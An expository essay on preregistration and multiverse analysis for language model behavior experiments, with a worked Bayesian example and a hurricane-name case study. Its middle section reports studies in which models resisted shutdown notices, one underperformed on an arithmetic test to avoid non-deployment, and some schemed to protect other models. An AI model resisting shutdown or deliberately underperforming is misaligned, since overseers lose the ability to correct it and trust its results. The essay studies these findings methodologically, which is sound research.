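# Multiverse analysis and preregistration in experiments on language model behavior

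## How a failed prediction about a language model can be blamed on the setup

Preregistration and multiverse analysis keep a study's conclusion from depending on choices its readers cannot see. Researchers who preregister a study publish its hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before they collect any data. In a multiverse analysis, researchers carry out the study in every way they consider defensible and report all the results. Psychologists and economists adopted both methods after many published findings in their fields failed to replicate. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) argues that people who run behavioral experiments on large language models should now do the same.

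Many experiments on language model behavior ask why a model does something, for example why it flatters its users or refuses a harmless request. Here, an account is an explanation of such behavior that can be used to make predictions. The small invented experiment below shows why accounts are hard to refute.

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question correctly and the user replies that a different option is right, the model often changes its answer. One account holds that training has made the model defer to users. A rival account holds that the model changes its answer only when it was already unsure. An experimenter picks 200 questions that the model has answered correctly twenty times out of twenty, and contradicts each answer once. The deference account predicts that the model will change at least 40 percent of its answers, while the uncertainty account predicts that it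 will change fewer than 10 percent. The model changes 6 percent, so the deference account's prediction has failed.

Defenders of the deference account can blame the setup, which is everything the experimenter fixes around the model, from the prompt to the scoring and the analysis. They can argue that the user's contradiction was too mild to count as pressure, that the conversation opened with instructions to be accurate, or that the scoring program looked for a single letter and missed replies such as "good point, it could well be B". Each of these is a post hoc objection, a fault that somebody finds in the setup only after seeing the result.

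### Why the failure does not single out the account

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this predicament in the early twentieth century. A hypothesis alone implies nothing about what an instrument will show. It does so only together with other assumptions about the instrument and the surroundings, which philosophers call auxiliary assumptions. Write H for the account, A₁ to Aₙ for the auxiliary assumptions and E for the predicted result. The experimenter's reasoning starts from

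(H and A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) implies E.

If E does not occur, it follows only that at least one item in the bracket is false. In Duhem's words, "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed."

Duhem concluded that no single experiment can decide between two theories. His main example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* retells it, is that light should travel faster in water than in air if it consists of particles, and slower if it consists of waves. Foucault found that it travels slower. Duhem argued that the particle theorists had also relied on assumptions about how a medium acts on the particles, and that with enough effort they could have built a particle optics that fitted Foucault's result. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the point from physics to all knowledge, arguing that a person can keep any belief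 in the face of any observation by changing enough of their other beliefs. He added that people usually prefer the smallest change that restores agreement with the observation, and for someone attached to a theory, that is usually a change to an assumption about the setup.

### What an experiment on a language model takes for granted

Every science has auxiliary assumptions, and some are specific to experiments on language models. Researchers have measured how much several of these can change a result.

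Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting of their prompts, such as capital letters, spacing and the mark between a label and its text. Across 53 tasks, with ten random formats for each, the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points of accuracy. In the most extreme case, LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy varied by 76 points. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, paraphrased the instructions for 39 tasks and tested 20 models. Replacing the word "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average performance of Flan-T5-large by 28 percent and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46 percent.

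Some of the sensitivity to prompt templates reported for older models, now long out of date, came from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with twelve prompt templates and scored the answers in two ways. On a set of science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates was 0.28 under conventional scoring and 0.005 when a second language model judged whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning. The two methods gave similar results on mathematics problems, where the conventional scoring already recognized equivalent expressions.

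Accuracy is measured against a right answer, but much research on behavior has none, and wording can still matter a great deal there. In the study nearest to the invented experiment, *AfriSyCo*, Awuni, Gyening and Owusu (2026) took questions in six African languages that a model had answered correctly and then named a wrong option. They compared follow-ups that called the option correct with follow-ups that called it merely a candidate. The stronger claim made models choose the wrong option more often in all three families of phrasing, but by 42.5 percentage points in one, 28.5 in another and 20.1 in the last. A prediction that the effect is positive would have been correct for all three, but a prediction of at least 40 points would have been correct for only one. *Read and Ignore* (2026), a study of self-directed agents, ran the model Qwen2.5-7B ten times with each prompt. The model stated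 that it needed an instruction in six runs with the original prompt, none with one rewording and all ten with another. A paraphrase can also erase a finding. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored 2.125 points further to the right on economic questions in Spanish than in English, but the difference shrank to −0.031 with a reworded questionnaire.

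In other experiments, wording mattered less. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) reports that paraphrasing clinical cases changed the decisions of three leading models in fewer than 9 percent of trials, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 3 percent that changed when the identical text was repeated. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), rewording the request shifted a model's stated preferences between countries far less than changing the occasion did, for instance from a news article to a school essay. General knowledge about prompt sensitivity is therefore not enough to tell whether a critic is right to blame the wording for a failed prediction.

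Another assumption concerns the scaffold, the software around a model that feeds it prompts, tools and intermediate results. The scaffold sets how many turns the model gets, what stays in its memory and how long its answers can be. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, varied only the length limit while Qwen3-8B worked on 1,319 school mathematics problems. The model got 0.08 percent right with a limit of eight tokens (words or parts of words), 51.55 percent with 256 and 93.18 percent with 1,024. Eight tokens is clearly too few, but an experimenter in a hurry might think 256 was more than enough.

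A language model usually samples each token at random from a list of probable ones, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Experimenters limit this variation with a temperature setting, which controls how random the choice is, and a fixed random seed. Several providers' interfaces reject both controls, so *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) compares six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, at each provider's default settings. The software that runs a model can also affect its answers. When Verma changed only the component that computes attention, one of the model's internal operations, the generated text differed on 39 to 55 percent of prompts.

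Researchers then have to turn the text into data. Verma applied three answer-reading rules to the same stored outputs, and accuracy ranged from 54.59 to 90.37 percent depending on the rule. Errors in reading answers can also create an apparent effect where none exists. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of compressed language, found that several models seemed to gain accuracy when they wrote more tersely, partly because the answer-reading program read short outputs more reliably.

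Many studies now use a second language model, called a judge model, to score the tested model's answers, which replaces an assumption about a parsing rule with one about the judge. Hua and colleagues compared their judge with human annotators and a second judge, and found close agreement. Vaccaro cites evidence from other work that judges can favor an answer because of its position and that their judgments can change between versions. Researchers also make an assumption about the version of the tested model. Providers may alter a model's behavior without changing its name, so a critic who reruns an experiment months later may be testing a model that behaves differently.

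### How much blame the setup absorbs

Logic alone can't determine whether the account or the auxiliary assumptions are to blame for a failed prediction, but probability theory can divide the blame between them. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) sets out the Bayesian treatment, in which the failure lowers the probability of each by a different amount, depending on how credible each was beforehand.

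Suppose a reader of the invented experiment gives the deference account a prior probability of 0.6 and the setup a 0.9 probability of being sound, and treats the two as independent. If the setup is sound, the prediction fails with probability 0.05 when the account is true and 0.9 when it is false. If the setup is unsound, the prediction fails with probability 0.8 whether or not the account is true, because a program that overlooks changed answers will report few of them. The weights below are the prior probability of each combination multiplied by the probability that the prediction fails under it. The last column repeats the calculation for a reader who gives the setup only a 0.5 probability of being sound.

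| Combination | Probability of failure | Weight, setup trusted at 0.9 | Weight, setup trusted at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account true, setup sound | 0.05 | 0.54 × 0.05 = 0.027 | 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015 |
| Account true, setup unsound | 0.80 | 0.06 × 0.80 = 0.048 | 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.240 |
| Account false, setup sound | 0.90 | 0.36 × 0.90 = 0.324 | 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.180 |
| Account false, setup unsound | 0.80 | 0.04 × 0.80 = 0.032 | 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.160 |
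| Total | | 0.431 | 0.595 |

After the failed prediction, the probability that the account is true is the sum of the first two weights divided by the total. With a trusted setup, that is 0.075 / 0.431, or about 0.17, so the account is now unlikely. With a doubtful setup, it is 0.255 / 0.595, or about 0.43, so a reader who leaned toward the account before the experiment now leans only slightly against it.

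A setup can easily move from the first column to the second. The six assumptions listed above concern wording, scaffold, sampling, parsing, judge and version. If each holds with probability 0.9, independently of the others, all six hold together with probability 0.53. For all six to hold together with probability 0.9, each must hold with probability of about 0.98.

Prior belief in the account also matters. Someone who gave the deference account and the setup each a prior probability of 0.9 would end at about 0.56 for the account and 0.60 for the setup, and would reasonably suspect the setup much more than a neutral reader does. Gershman stresses that such stubbornness need not come from wishful thinking, because it follows from the same arithmetic everyone else uses.

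The failed prediction is itself some evidence against the setup, and the table already counts it: the neutral reader's trust in the setup falls from 0.9 to 0.81. A critic who accepted 0.9 before the experiment needs further evidence to say afterwards that it should have been 0.5. That change raises the account's probability from 0.17 to 0.43 without any new observation. Trust in the setup must therefore be established before the test, when neither side knows which answer will suit it.

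Philosophers disagree about how much the Bayesian treatment achieves. Strevens (2001), in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses*, argued that its standard form begs the question against those who think the problem has no solution, and offered another Bayesian solution. Mayo, in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, rejected the whole approach. She argued that scientists often do find out which assumption was at fault by testing the auxiliary assumptions separately. The probabilities in the example are only somebody's judgments, and separate tests are the best way to support them. Many such tests are easy to run on language models. Verma counted how many answers ran into the length limit and found that all of them did at eight tokens and 0.2 percent did at 1,024. *CAVEWOMAN* reports no gain in accuracy where the program could read fewer than 95 percent of the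 uncompressed answers. Awuni and colleagues asked their questions again with the options in a different order, to check that the first correct answer had not been luck, and found a similar effect among the 611 cases that passed. An experimenter can run any of these checks without knowing which account is true.

### The experimenter who selects and the critic who objects

Two different people can exploit a doubtful setup, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the other.

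Every study involves choices that the experimenter could reasonably have made differently, known as researcher degrees of freedom. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken compared them to a garden of forking paths, in which each choice leads to further choices and each complete path to its own result. The textbook chapter *Preregistration* notes that five decisions with five justifiable options each make 3,125 paths. An experimenter who tries several and reports only the one that worked will mislead readers, perhaps unintentionally. If a setup has a one in twenty chance of producing a spurious success, twenty independent setups have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one. The cost of recruiting participants discourages such searches in research on people, but Vaccaro observes that another run on a language model takes seconds and costs cents. Vaccaro also observes that published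 papers usually don't mention the prompts that were abandoned.

An experimenter can search the list of setup choices for a combination that favors an account. After a failed prediction is published, a critic can search the same list for a flaw to blame for the failure. An honest experimenter who tried a single setup and reported it in full is as exposed to this as a careless one.

Preregistration is a public, time-stamped commitment to the hypotheses, the setup and the analysis, made before the data exist. It mainly separates confirmatory analyses, which the researchers fixed in advance to test a hypothesis, from exploratory ones, which they chose after seeing data. Researchers can still explore, and readers can tell which results came from exploration. For language models, the commitment should include the exact prompts and the model version. Under Vaccaro's proposed template, researchers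 also report how many prompts they tried beforehand. These commitments bind the experimenter but not a critic of the experiment.

A registered report also involves a journal. Before the study begins, the researchers submit their plan, referees review it, and the journal agrees to publish the outcome whatever it is. Referees can therefore object to the setup while it can still be changed. However, later critics may not have been among the referees, and they may not feel bound by what the referees accepted.

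In a multiverse analysis, researchers run every combination of setup and analysis choices they judge defensible, and report every result. Each combination is called a specification. In psychology this has mostly meant analyzing one set of data in many ways. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three measures, two ways of processing the data, three statistical models and two methods of estimation, which makes 36 specifications. With a language model, researchers can also repeat the experiment itself under each prompt and scaffold. This lets them answer some objections in advance. If few answers change under a dozen phrasings, several of them forceful, the complaint that the user was too mild is much weaker. Objections about something the researchers never varied remain unanswered.

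Researchers must also choose which specifications to include in the multiverse. Short and colleagues distinguish defensible specifications, which could each stand alone in a published study, from equivalent ones, which measure the same thing. "The answer is B" and "Could it be B?" are both defensible ways to contradict a model, but they apply different amounts of pressure, so their average may not describe the effect of either. Researchers who choose their specifications after seeing results also regain the freedom that the method was supposed to remove, so *Preregistration* recommends registering the multiverse too.

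A specification curve plots the estimates from all specifications in order of size and marks, under each one, the choices that produced it. A reader can see whether an effect appears in nearly all specifications or only with one prompt or scoring rule. Researchers often add a statistical test of the whole set.

### Objections that turned out to be right

Disregarding every objection raised after a result would be a mistake. In the nineteenth century, the planet Uranus did not move as Newton's theory predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier blamed an auxiliary assumption, that the solar system had only seven planets, and calculated where an eighth would have to be. Astronomers found Neptune there in 1846. Le Verrier later explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, with a planet called Vulcan. Vulcan does not exist. Newton's theory was wrong about Mercury's orbit,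 and Einstein's general relativity eventually explained the irregularity. Both objections came after a failed prediction and blamed it on an unknown planet, but astronomers could tell them apart because they could look for each planet.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a correct objection to the setup of a language model experiment. Lakretz and colleagues had found in 2022 that people do better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the task. When Lampinen added a few worked examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. The objection was post hoc, but Lampinen tested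 it with a new experiment that could have shown it was wrong.

A post hoc objection deserves weight when it implies a new result that someone can check. This rule does not decide every case. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models match or surpass average human performance on puzzles in which the solver sees one string of letters change and must change another in the same way. Lewis and Mitchell found that performance fell when they shuffled the alphabet, and concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues answered that a shuffled alphabet requires the solver to count positions, which models do badly without a tool such as code execution. An experimenter can supply the tool and see whether performance recovers. But the two sides had not agreed on what analogical reasoning means before seeing the results, so a recovery would not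 show whether counting is an obstacle in this task or part of the ability under test.

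## The shutdown dispute: two groups, different wordings, no agreed test

In 2025, two research groups disagreed about why some language models fail to comply with a shutdown notice. Neither group had committed in advance to a wording, a measure or a way of interpreting the results.

The dispute began when Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, reported that some models did not comply with a shutdown notice they received while solving a set of mathematics problems (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025, *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*). One possible explanation is that these models have a drive to preserve themselves. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, proposed a simpler one. The prompt asked the model both to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, and did not make clear which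 mattered more.

### DeepMind's reanalysis

The DeepMind team rebuilt the environment from transcripts Palisade had released. The model requests one problem at a time and submits all its answers at the end. The third problem comes with a notice that the next request will shut down the machine. To comply, the model has to make that request anyway and lose its chance to submit.

The DeepMind team counted a model as compliant only if its next action was the request, so a model that briefly explored its surroundings before making the request counted as non-compliant. Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade had counted only the episodes in which a model prevented the shutdown. The choice of measure probably matters a good deal. When the prompt told Gemini 2.5 Pro beforehand to allow a shutdown, it complied in all of Palisade's tests but in only 84 percent of DeepMind's, although small differences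 between the environments may account for some of the gap.

The team ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five conditions.

| Condition | Episodes in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| Shutdown notice without advance warning | 7% |
| Advance warning that a notice may come and that the model must comply | 84% |
| Warning that also gives the shutdown instruction precedence over all others | 100% |
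| Same precedence, but the model also learns that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| No warning, and the shutdown request comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The fourth condition raises the stakes. The team reasoned that a survival drive would be most likely to override clear instructions there, but this did not happen. The last condition is a control that keeps the shutdown but removes the conflict between the two instructions.

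The team found the successful wording by reading Gemini's written reasoning. Whenever the model failed to comply after an advance warning, its reasoning mentioned a need to finish the main task or save its progress. The reasoning also mentioned that the notice might be part of the puzzle in 33 percent of the non-compliant episodes without a warning and in 89 percent of the much smaller number with one. Models' explanations of their own behavior are often inaccurate, but here the reasoning suggested a change to the prompt that the team could test.

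A wording adjusted while watching one model might work only on that model, so the team gave the same wording to OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Neither tried to avoid shutdown in 500 episodes, with or without the higher stakes, and both complied every time in the control. At 95 percent confidence, zero failures in 1,000 episodes is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3 percent, and zero in 500 with a rate of up to 0.6 percent. The team acknowledged that more episodes or a modified environment might bring the behavior back.

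### Why Palisade's clearer wordings did not always work

Commenters had already raised the objection about conflicting instructions after Palisade announced its first results. In response, Schlatter and colleagues wrote four clearer prompts, all of which told the model to allow the shutdown even if it had not completed the task. One stated this as a numbered condition, another used capital letters for emphasis, and the strongest added that the instruction "should take priority over literally any other instruction." The clearer prompts reduced the behavior, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still did not comply. The coding model codex-mini prevented the shutdown in 47 percent of tests despite being told to allow it even with the task unfinished.

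Google DeepMind then tried Palisade's clearer prompts in its own environment and found them less effective than its own wording, so the difference between the environments can't fully explain the results, and the wording must matter too. Both DeepMind's prompt and Palisade's strongest prompt gave the shutdown priority, but DeepMind's also told the model to keep requesting problems. The team added this instruction after noticing that Gemini sometimes issued no command at all, apparently as its way of accepting the shutdown. DeepMind's strict measure, unlike Palisade's, counts such an episode as a failure. DeepMind's prompt thus both ranked the instructions and explained what compliance looked like, and because the team did not report the effect of each change separately, it is hard to say which part of the wording mattered.

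The groups also tested different models, and the three DeepMind tested did not include codex-mini. Palisade's researchers later said they had tried DeepMind's wording on other models from their original set, and that it did not bring the rate to zero in every model.

A commenter on Palisade's post suspected that training on tasks with automatically checked answers had made the models act as if a hidden grader were watching. The commenter therefore wrote a new prompt that described the exercise as a scoring scheme, in which a model that receives a shutdown notice earns points only for the shutdown. With this prompt, o3 and o4-mini never avoided shutdown in 100 runs, and codex-mini avoided it once in 100. The commenter had refined the prompt on o4-mini and codex-mini, so the o3 result is the least affected by that tuning. The prompt also clarified how to submit answers and what "task" meant,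 so it too changed several things at once.

Two of Palisade's other results fit poorly with the idea that the models were just unsure which instruction ranked higher. OpenAI trains its models to prioritize the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, over the user's messages. When Schlatter and colleagues moved the shutdown instruction to the system prompt, the models complied less often. They also complied less often when the prompt warned that they would never run again after the shutdown. A similar threat made no difference in DeepMind's higher-stakes condition, perhaps because the prompt already made clear which instruction came first. Schlatter and colleagues thought the models had probably recognized Palisade's warning as fiction, and wrote in the comments that a survival drive was mostly not a good explanation of their results.

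The two groups therefore disagreed less about self-preservation than it might appear. DeepMind took the large rise in compliance under both groups' wordings as evidence against a strong drive to survive. It allowed that models might have a mild preference for survival, but argued that the environment was too sensitive to wording to measure one. Schlatter and colleagues put more weight on the remaining cases in which models disobeyed an explicit instruction. Both positions can be right, since a model with no drive to survive may still be hard to interrupt.

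### The reply in the comments

The strongest objection to DeepMind's conclusion came from a commenter who accepted all its numbers. It relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals give a system reason to pursue the same intermediate steps. Staying switched on is one such step, because a system that has shut down cannot finish anything. The commenter argued that the models may well follow this reasoning but give more weight to an explicit instruction. If so, a clear instruction changes the behavior but not the reasoning, which could still lead to other unwanted behavior that no instruction mentions.

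One of the DeepMind researchers replied by distinguishing two versions of the idea. In the narrow version, a model avoids shutdown because shutdown would interrupt its task. In the general version, training has given the model a tendency to preserve itself whatever the task. The researcher thought that instruction-following and the narrow version together explained every result, and no longer considered the case evidence for the general one. The commenter had never meant to rely on the general version. In the commenter's view, a system that concludes in each new session that shutdown would interfere with its goal is about as dangerous as one with a lasting drive to preserve itself.

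The table sets three accounts against DeepMind's most informative conditions. The predictions are reconstructions, since nobody wrote any down beforehand.

| Account | Precedence made explicit | Precedence explicit, model to be wiped | Shutdown after the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong drive to survive | Resists | Resists | Resists |
| Avoids shutdown to finish the task, unless an instruction clearly forbids it | Complies | Complies | Complies |
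| Cannot tell which instruction ranks higher | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| Observed | Complied | Complied | Complied |

The experiments are strong evidence against a strong drive to survive, at least in this environment. They cannot distinguish between the other two accounts, which predict the same result in every column. The control does not help, because a model that has already submitted its answers no longer has a task to protect.

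The participants discussed further experiments, but these would not have separated the accounts either, because both sides expected the same results. One commenter asked whether a general statement that the model's real goal is to obey the user's intent would remove the behavior, and guessed that it would not. The person who replied also expected it to fail, but because the model could not tell what the user intended in such a strange situation. Another commenter suggested creating the competing goal through training instead of through the prompt, and a DeepMind researcher agreed that resistance would probably be stronger.

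### The same test or a different question

The DeepMind researchers saw the clarified wording as the same test with a source of noise removed. On their view, a model with a drive to survive should still show it when the instructions are clear, so if the behavior disappears, the first result came from the wording. *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* (2026), on which two of these researchers advised, makes this a general rule that a behavior was probably an artifact of ambiguity if it disappears when the experimenter clarifies the task's priorities.

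The commenter who invoked instrumental convergence was asking a different question. The original prompt tests what a model does when its task conflicts with a shutdown and the instructions don't fully settle which comes first, while the clarified prompt tests whether the model obeys once the instructions settle it. Real deployment instructions rarely cover every conflict, so someone worried about deployments may care more about the original test, and for them clarifying the prompt removes the ambiguity they want to study.

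The two sides disagreed about whether the original warning was ambiguous. One commenter compared the situation to a mathematics quiz in which the student knows beforehand to hand over the pen if somebody comes to take it, and would be behaving strangely if they hid it. A DeepMind researcher answered that an escape room was a better comparison, because a player who hears that taking the next key will end the game early may reasonably treat the announcement as part of the puzzle. Both comparisons are plausible, and compliance rates alone cannot show which is better.

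The rule also assumes that a clarification changes only clarity. *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* applies it to an arithmetic test in which the model reads that it will not be deployed if it scores above 50 percent. DeepSeek R1 scored 50 percent or lower in about 60 percent of runs, although it could answer nearly everything correctly. In one revised version that rate fell to 6.5 percent, and the paper concludes that confusion about the user's wishes caused the low scores. But that version also said that the passage about consequences was for developers and that models should ignore it. This label may have weakened any motive to avoid those consequences as well as clearing up the confusion.

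The companion post, *Why Did My Model Do That?*, describes changing the prompt as the most effective way to test a hypothesis about a model's motives, but acknowledges this same problem: "how can you determine what your counterfactual actually changes?" In the comments, a critic disputed that confusion fully explained a similar result for o3, and one of the post's writers regretted stating the conclusion so strongly.

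According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a Google DeepMind team found that scheming and sabotage for self-preservation almost vanished when prompts left out language stressing the model's goal. The computer scientist Dawn Song, whose team had reported that models act to protect one another from shutdown, told the magazine that her prompts contained no such language. Anyone with the prompts can check her claim, but it is harder to check whether two prompts test the same question.

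### What a registration by one group would have changed

If Palisade had preregistered its first experiment, readers would have known whether the published prompt was the first one tried or the most striking of many. Palisade partly addressed this later by releasing the code and unfiltered transcripts of more than a hundred experiments. A registration could also have included a prompt that put shutdown first and a decision rule stating which results would support which account. The original experiment would then have tested the objection about conflicting instructions.

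DeepMind would also have benefited from preregistration. Its work on Gemini was exploratory, because the team read the model's reasoning, revised the prompt and measured again. The runs on o3 and o4-mini were closer to a confirmatory test, since the wording already existed. If the team had registered that wording and its prediction before those runs, readers could have been sure that it had not chosen the models or the measure after seeing the results. A registration would also have recorded how many wordings the team tried before reaching 100 percent.

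Neither registration would have obliged the other group to accept its wording. DeepMind could still have called Palisade's registered prompt ambiguous, and Palisade could have replied that a model should not need such careful instructions. Even a shared decision rule might have failed unless it contained the prompt itself. The groups could have agreed that self-preservation would lose support if "a clear statement of precedence" produced full compliance, but still disagreed about whether Palisade's strongest prompt was clear enough.

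Running every wording would not have avoided the problem either, because the two sides disagreed about whether the wordings measured the same thing. Gemini's compliance rates under the three prompts were 7, 84 and 100 percent. Their average, about 64 percent, is not close to the rate for any of the prompts, and it would rise if someone added further clarified prompts.

Some claims do not depend on resolving this dispute. Palisade Research's *Help Keep AI Under Human Control*, a fundraising post from December 2025, describes most behavioral research as existence proofs, demonstrations that a model can behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A prompt that eliminates the behavior does not refute an existence proof, though it may refute an explanation of the behavior. Palisade says it is now building tools to vary prompts, environments and model versions systematically. BlueDot Impact's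 *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, a one-week replication that used Palisade's looser measure, proposes a more targeted test that would keep DeepMind's clarification and look for conditions that bring the behavior back without making the instructions ambiguous again. Such a test could settle the dispute only if both groups agreed before the first run on which conditions count as unambiguous.

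## Hurricane names: the specification curve and the choice of what to include

Palisade and DeepMind ran separate experiments with different prompts, measures and models. In an earlier dispute about hurricane names, both sides started with the same storms but disagreed about how to analyze them.

In 2014, Kiju Jung, Sharon Shavitt and colleagues reported in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that hurricanes with more feminine names had killed more people in the United States. They argued that people find such storms less threatening and take fewer precautions. Nine people rated the names on an 11-point scale from very masculine to very feminine, and the team compared these ratings with the deaths from each hurricane since 1950.

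Critics objected immediately. One pointed out in National Geographic's *Why Have Female Hurricanes Killed More People Than Male Ones?* (2014) that hurricanes had only female names until 1979 and were deadlier in those years, which could produce the pattern even if people ignored the names. Jung's team had already analyzed the earlier and later storms separately. The effect was in the same direction as in the full data, but it was not statistically significant (the usual threshold is a result that would occur less than 5 percent of the time if names made no difference). Shavitt replied, according to New Statesman (2014), that the 54 storms since 1979 were too few to test separately and that the effect was significant in the full set.

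The journal then published four critical letters, each with a different analysis in which the effect went away (summarized in Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson's *Specification Curve*, 2015). Two letters objected to including storms with extreme death tolls. Malter wanted to add a term that lets the effect of a storm's intensity depend on the damage it caused. Bakkensen and Larson argued that damage should not be in the analysis at all. Jung's team stood by their result. The subtitle of their *Reply to Maley* (2014) begins "Yes, appropriate modeling of fatality counts confirms female hurricanes are deadlier." In *Reply to Christensen and Christensen and to Malter* (2014), they also pointed to their experiments, in which people judged storms with female names less risky.

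By then each side had regressions that supported it, and readers could not tell how many other regressions would have supported either one.

### Listing the defensible specifications

To answer that question, Simonsohn and colleagues proposed the specification curve, in which researchers list the reasonable specifications, estimate and plot every one, and test the whole set together. They call a specification reasonable if it fits the theory, is likely to be statistically valid and does not duplicate another. For example, taking the logarithm of a number plus 1 and taking the logarithm of the same number plus 1.1 count as one choice.

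The supplement to the published version, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020), *Specification curve analysis*, gives the options and the reasons for them.

| Choice | Jung's team | Alternatives on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Storms to leave out | The two deadliest, Katrina and Audrey | None; Katrina only; the two deadliest and up to three of the most damaging others |
| Femininity of the name | Rating from 1 to 11 | Male or female |
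| Statistical model | Negative binomial regression, a model for counts | Linear regression on the logarithm of deaths |
| Property damage | In dollars | Logarithm of dollars |
| Where the name should matter | More in storms with greater damage and lower air pressure | More in storms with greater damage, alone or together with other measures of strength; equally in all storms |
| Adjustment for time | None | Year, or before and after 1979, each combined with damage |

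Jung's team first ran the analysis with Katrina (1,833 deaths) and Audrey (416 deaths) included, then dropped both because the model fitted poorly. Poor fit is a respectable reason, but a textbook by one of the team's members suggests 35 ways of dealing with the same problem. The team also had a choice of which prediction to test. Their stated hypothesis was that feminine names lead to more deaths, which suggests an effect in storms generally, but they tested whether the effect grew with damage. Their reasonable justification was that failing to prepare for a harmless storm causes no deaths.

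Simonsohn and colleagues counted 1,728 specifications. The options listed in the supplement multiply to only 864, half as many, so the list appears to leave out a choice between two options. A multiverse can be hard to reconstruct without the code, even from a careful description.

### What the curve showed

In the 2015 version, the estimates ranged from one fewer death to twelve more deaths when a hurricane had a feminine name. Of the 1,728 specifications, 1,704 showed an effect in the same direction as Jung's team had found, but only 37, or about 2 percent, were statistically significant.

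The few negative estimates required an unusual combination of choices, including linear regression, the logarithm of damage and no adjustment for the year. A critic could have used one of these specifications to claim that hurricanes with male names are deadlier, but the curve would have shown how unusual that specification was.

All the specifications listed in the supplement use property damage, and none adds Malter's extra term. The curve therefore stays close to the analysis Jung's team preferred, but the result still depends on details nobody had argued for. Even with the original storms and the original treatment of damage, changing almost any other choice made the effect nonsignificant. Simonsohn and colleagues remarked that the journal could have published nearly 1,700 letters criticizing the finding and 37 replies defending it. They concluded that a reader could judge the finding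 without first deciding whether Malter was right.

### Testing all the specifications together

The 1,728 specifications all use nearly the same storms, so if chance makes the female-named storms deadlier in one specification, it will probably do so in most of the others. A count of 1,704 out of 1,728 is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the specifications were independent. An invented example with six storms and eight specifications is small enough to work through by hand.

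| Storm | Name | All deaths | Direct deaths only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Female | 24 | 20 |
| 2 | Female | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | Female | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | Male | 9 | 8 |
| 5 | Male | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | Male | 2 | 1 |

An analyst must choose whether to count all deaths or only direct ones, whether to include the deadliest storm, and whether to compare means or medians. These three choices, with two options each, give eight specifications. With all deaths, all storms and means, the estimate is 13 − 5 = 8 extra deaths for a female name. The next table lists the eight estimates in order, like a specification curve turned on its side.

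| Extra deaths, female names | Deaths counted | Deadliest storm | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct | Excluded | Means |
| 2 | Direct | Excluded | Medians |
| 2.5 | All | Excluded | Means |
| 3 | Direct | Included | Medians |
| 3.5 | All | Excluded | Medians |
| 6 | Direct | Included | Means |
| 6 | All | Included | Medians |
| 8 | All | Included | Means |

All eight estimates are positive, and their median is 3.25. The exclusion column shows that much of the effect comes from storm 1.

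To test the eight estimates together, the analyst checks how often similar results would arise if names had nothing to do with deaths. There are 20 ways to give three of the six storms female names. For each one, the analyst keeps the deaths as they are, reassigns the names and recalculates all eight estimates. The median is at least 3.25 in 5 of the 20 assignments, counting the real one, so the p-value is 0.25. All eight estimates are also positive in 5 of the 20, whereas the chance would be 1 in 256 if their signs were independent coin flips. The agreement among the eight analyses is therefore weak evidence here that names are related to deaths.

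The real hurricanes have far too many possible name assignments to test them all, so Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names at random 500 times and ran all 1,728 specifications on each shuffled dataset. They summarized each curve with three statistics.

| Statistic | Real data | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate | 1.63 extra deaths | 0.459 |
| Specifications with the predicted sign | 1,704 of 1,728 | 0.156 |
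| Specifications with the predicted sign and significant | 37 of 1,728 | 0.850 |

The last p-value means that 425 of the 500 shuffled datasets, in which names could not matter, had at least 37 significant specifications. The real curve looked much like the shuffled ones. Names could still have an effect. A difference of one or two deaths per storm would be easy to miss with fewer than a hundred hurricanes and death tolls that vary enormously.

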